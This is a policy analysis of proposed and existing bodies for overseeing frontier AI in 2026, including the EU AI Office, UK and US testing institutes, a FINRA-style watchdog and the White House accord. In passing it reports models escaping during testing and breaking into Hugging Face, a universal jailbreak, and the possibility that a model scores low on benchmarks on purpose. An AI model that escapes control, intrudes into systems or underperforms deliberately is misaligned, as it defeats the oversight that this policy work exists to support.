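The office has also used its powers in response to the summer's hacking incidents. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a summary of that story in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing. If a company refused to answer the office's questions by arguing that the Act does not, a court might have to decide.

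No earlier regulator had done this. The US Federal Trade Commission can also question AI companies, but it would have to show that a company had broken consumer law before it could get a model off the market. On September 11, a European Commission spokesman warned that the EU could recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The office doesn't appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model yet.

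The main weakness of the European Commission's AI Office is its staffing. The post of head of AI safety was empty from June 2024 until December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). In 2026 the Commission told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit had 36 staff. Even if all 38 extra people Fortune reported joined the unit, it would have 74. The think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

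A small staff has to choose its priorities. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights among the systemic risks that developers must address, alongside weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, quotes Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who fears that enforcement will cover only the risks that get the most press coverage, cyberattacks and loss of control. Her concern fits Biber's theory, because large-scale discrimination is harder to see than a cyberattack.

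Companies that build products on a general-purpose AI model can now report suspected violations by its developer to the EU's AI Office through a dedicated channel. If a bank, a hospital and a recruiter all complained about the same model, the office could connect the complaints and notice a shared failure, which their own regulators probably couldn't. However, the channel is for reporting violations, and a model can comply with the AI Act and still make the same mistake in every product that uses it.

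### Testing by consent

The UK's AI Security Institute, which opened as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the government's science and technology department. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 advanced models. According to Gadinis, the institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak (a method that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any subject) and published the result.

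The UK's AI Security Institute tests AI models and their safeguards before release, which no British regulator had done before. Medicines and financial regulators examine products built on a model rather than the model itself, usually after the model is on sale, and they have few staff who could attack its safeguards. But the institute can't require developers to hand over a model, and they can release one whatever the tests find.

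Private groups can also get this kind of access. In the spring of 2026, four developers gave the research group METR a month of access to unreleased models. Voluntary access alone is therefore a weak argument for a public body. A stronger argument is that some tests, such as those of whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon, need classified knowledge.

The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department. Its tests gave it some influence over the release of GPT-5.6 and the return of Claude Fable 5, although it couldn't block either.

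The center's influence depends on politics. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the administration replaced its first choice to lead the center because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Kahn adds that the center is thought to have lost influence as agencies competed to lead on AI. The center could keep its staff and its agreements with developers while officials make the important decisions elsewhere.

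### State offices and registered inspectors

California and New York have given AI duties to existing bodies. California's emergency services office now receives companies' summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. No federal regulator had required such summaries. New York's office will also publish annual reports.

Neither state has an equivalent of the federal testing center. California has turned to private inspectors, whom it registered in September 2026, according to Gadinis. He points out that they have no common written inspection standard. One inspector could check whether a company followed its own safety plan, while another checked whether the plan was any good, and the public might not be able to tell their reports apart.

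### An industry-funded watchdog

On July 14, 2026, the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a US standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises stockbrokers. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. Any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as a frontier model, wherever it comes from and whether or not its weights are public.
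2. Developers voluntarily share such models for up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests them for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. It updates the tests often and eventually keeps some of them secret, so that developers can't train for them.
4. Once the tests prove reliable, a model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.
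5. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

Benchmarks can catch a small but capable model that a compute threshold would miss. But a developer would know only after training whether its model qualified, and a model could score low on purpose.

The plan drew unusually wide support. Kahn lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among its backers, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Hassabis, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all wanted outside testing and a single American-led system. The companies' ready agreement on their own regulator is a reason to pay attention to their conflict of interest. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted a voluntary start on practical grounds but wanted a clear path to compulsory rules.

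The bigger gap is that a testing rule tied to release or US deployment wouldn't necessarily cover a model that a company uses only for research. OpenAI attributed the break-in at Hugging Face mainly to such a model. Kahn makes a similar point about models that foreign governments develop for their armed forces.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The new regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as FINRA does, but its funding and tests were undecided. By September, Gadinis was describing a version that would report to a Treasury official. The SEC has long supervised a private regulator, but its authority concerns securities, so Congress would probably have to change the law before the SEC could make AI developers join a similar body.

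Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, thought a body modeled on FINRA could be reasonable but identified five problems in its design. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser.

1. **Independence.** Companies that pay for their own evaluation may get lenient results, as happened with credit ratings.
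2. **National security.** The body would learn which models could do serious damage, so foreign spies would want its files. Tight control by the intelligence agencies could turn it into one of their branches, but too much distance from them could leave dangerous capabilities unexamined.
3. **Legitimacy.** Other countries may not accept standards from an American body that industry pays for. The public may not trust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.
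4. **Access and talent.** Developers now decide who may test each model and on what terms. Most people who can do the tests well work in industry.
5. **Measurement.** Nobody has a settled way to measure what a frontier model can do. A certificate can also go out of date when the model changes.

A government agency would also face all of these problems except the first, which is specific to industry funding. To address that one, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that neutral funders pay for defining what "safe" means, while companies pay only for shared testing tools. That would remove the most direct influence, though companies could still lobby the people who write the definitions.

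### Designs that need a new law

In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026), a Harvard law professor who ran President Obama's regulatory review office, proposes a public agency with five members. It could investigate companies, require regular reports, write rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Sunstein is unsure whether the commission should license models or take its funding from AI companies. It might generally have to weigh costs against benefits when writing rules, and might have to publish a report on the risks within 90 days of its creation.

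Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have worked on a narrower bill. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A company could challenge a decision to block its model in federal court. The senators hadn't published a text by mid-September, and the main dispute was over who would test the models.

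Their draft would also override state AI laws. If the final text covered only releases, it could remove California's rules on internal use without replacing them. The country would then have the power to stop dangerous products but would lose its main source of compulsory information about what happens before release.

On September 24, senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill for a permanent AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that the bill proposed fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A single violation that lasted a year could cost about $91 million, far more than under California's law but much less than the EU's maximum for a large company. The bill hasn't become law. Senator Bernie Sanders went further and called for a pause in AI development until the country had a new cabinet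 agency.

| Design | Risks covered | Powers | Funding | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Hacking, biological threats, deception and other high-risk capabilities | Tests before release, voluntary at first | Mostly industry | Independent experts on the board, under federal oversight |
| Treasury-backed plan | Model safety, especially cybersecurity | Undecided | Undecided | Under the SEC or a Treasury official |
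| Sunstein's commission | Broad, from current to catastrophic risks | Investigate, write rules, fine companies, issue emergency orders | Undecided, perhaps industry | Five members, whom the president could probably dismiss |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Catastrophic risks from the most advanced models | Block releases, subject to the courts | Undecided | Undecided |
| AI Safety Board | AI risk management and security | Daily fines | Presumably the federal budget | Inside the Commerce Department |

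Most of these designs leave slow or economic risks uncovered. Hassabis asks how people will make a living once AI does much of the work, but he leaves that question to the rest of society and keeps it out of the body's tests. The Senate draft focuses on catastrophes. Sunstein's commission has the widest scope, but a duty to weigh costs and benefits could make it hard to act on harms that nobody can measure well, such as a gradual loss of trust.

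None of the designs clearly deals with correlated failure either, although a body that already had every frontier model could check them for shared mistakes with little extra effort.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

An American agency, unlike a government department, could once have leaders whom the president couldn't dismiss over an unwelcome decision. Congress gave members of the Federal Trade Commission this protection in 1914, allowing a president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct in office. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 1935 on the grounds that the commission worked partly like a legislature and partly like a court.

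In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the commission, without alleging any of those faults. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for the president and overturned the 1935 decision. Gadinis interprets the ruling as leaving only the Federal Reserve outside the president's control. Sunstein thinks that a few other exceptions are possible but that Congress probably can't create an independent AI commission.

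The loss matters for AI because officials who can block dangerous models can also use that power to punish a company or favour its competitors. In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to loosen its limits on military use, and in June the Commerce Department required a licence for the company's best models. Even if the two decisions were unconnected, officials who work for the same president can't easily prove it. An independent commission could have made the licensing decision more credible.

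The ruling weakens the case for an independent agency but leaves some arguments for a new agency unaffected. It is also no reason to give the job to existing commissions such as the SEC, which have lost the same protection. An industry-funded body might keep its board out of the president's direct control, but he could still put pressure on it through the agency that supervised it.

Other safeguards don't depend on job security. A statute could, for example, require officials to publish their reasons for blocking a model, and the Senate draft already includes an appeal. Sunstein also suggests that a president could publicly promise not to dismiss members without cause, though he admits nobody could enforce it.

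### Written standards and outside auditors

Gadinis concludes that the United States shouldn't rely on an agency at all. He argues that AI companies already have many of the necessary procedures. The leading developers publish safety frameworks that specify which capabilities would stop a launch. Microsoft's review of sensitive uses of AI has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019 and once stopped the company from putting live facial recognition on police body cameras.

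In his view, no outsider checks that companies follow these procedures. He wants an independent board to write a standard for frontier developers, and auditors to verify that each company meets it, as in international accounting.

The proposal would give California's inspectors a standard to inspect against, and a company could use the same audit in many countries. Officials also wouldn't need to understand every new model. But an audit of procedures can show only that a company did what the standard requires. If the standard is based on what companies already do, it will probably leave out the risks they ignore, including the effects of many firms using the same model.

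The accounting example also depends on a strong public regulator. The standard-setters became independent because the SEC refused to recognise their rules until they did. An American regulator that put similar pressure on AI companies would now answer to the president, which is the problem Gadinis wants to avoid. The European Commission might be able to apply that pressure instead, since the EU's AI Act has no official technical standard for general-purpose models yet.

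### The White House accord

What the United States adopted was weaker than any of these designs. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

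1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They should also keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the other three.

The White House's accord with the AI industry creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president said he would rather work with the companies than regulate them.

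The accord covers training, which the Commerce Department's licence requirement for Anthropic did not. If OpenAI had followed the accord in July, its controls should have applied to the models that broke into Hugging Face. The Federal Trade Commission may also be able to enforce the accord indirectly, because it can sue companies that deceive the public, and a company that promised an audit but never held one might have done that. But the commission's members now work for a president who prefers to let companies police themselves.

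The government task force overseeing the next steps held its first official meeting on October 15, 2026. It asked the president's science advisers to study three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and control of models and accountability for them. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force has 120 days, which would end in mid-February 2027. None of the three areas is economic. A financial crash caused by AI might count as a failure of critical infrastructure, but job losses or the exclusion of borrowers wouldn't obviously fit any of the three.

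Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He once led the SEC, so he has experience overseeing a body like FINRA. But his current job makes the second problem on Nguyen and colleagues' list more likely, because an intelligence chief has good reasons to keep test results secret.

On December 3 the companies and the task force agreed on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that by December 31 each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce how it plans to introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will "aim" to have a board committee review its compliance by then.

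The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. It also lacks the independent standard that Gadinis considers essential. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they would help decide what their own auditors look for. Microsoft, Amazon and other large companies aren't among the six signatories.

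### A new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so sponsors of any bill to create an AI agency will have to reintroduce it. Thune will also lose control of the Senate's agenda, and Cruz will lose control of its Commerce Committee.

Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' leader in the House, had already called for slower AI development in September (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*, 2026). The news site Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026). But Trump has said that a strong and smart president is the only guardrail AI needs. He can veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.

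The new majority can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature, and the law firm WilmerHale expects it to do both in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). A committee could subpoena documents about internal testing that no federal regulator now receives, but it would learn only about particular companies and incidents and couldn't supervise the industry continuously.

### A British authority to look for gaps

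Lord Holmes, a Conservative member of the UK House of Lords, introduced a bill in 2023 to create an AI Authority. It would address the slower risks that most American proposals leave out. Holmes writes in *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation* that the authority would coordinate existing regulators, look for gaps between them and monitor systemic risks across the economy. The bill would also turn the government's voluntary AI principles into law.

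This is close to what the UK government's central function is already supposed to do, but a statute would make the work a legal duty. Ministers couldn't quietly drop it, and an authority with a duty to look for gaps would find it harder to leave its analysis unpublished. Holmes cites Ada Lovelace Institute research in which 89% of people supported an independent AI regulator, but that doesn't show they wanted this particular kind.

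An authority like this could address the ten-lender problem if it had the power to make regulators share their data. It would be less useful against a frontier developer, because Britain would need a separate law to stop a release. The bill is unlikely to pass, because bills from individual members rarely become law without government support. The first version passed the Lords in 2024 but lapsed when the government called an election.

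### International steps

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to collect evidence but not to regulate. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and report each year on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. That remit is broad enough to include jobs, inequality and public trust, so the panel could track slow changes that most of the American designs would miss. It has to rely on published research and whatever governments and companies choose to share.

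On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His term ends on December 31, so his successor will have to pursue the agreement. A year would be very fast for a treaty, especially one that let inspectors into private laboratories.

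Smaller groups can move more quickly. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", according to TNW's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Shared alerts could reveal a fault that affects several developers' models and that each developer might miss alone. But the Paris Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign it.
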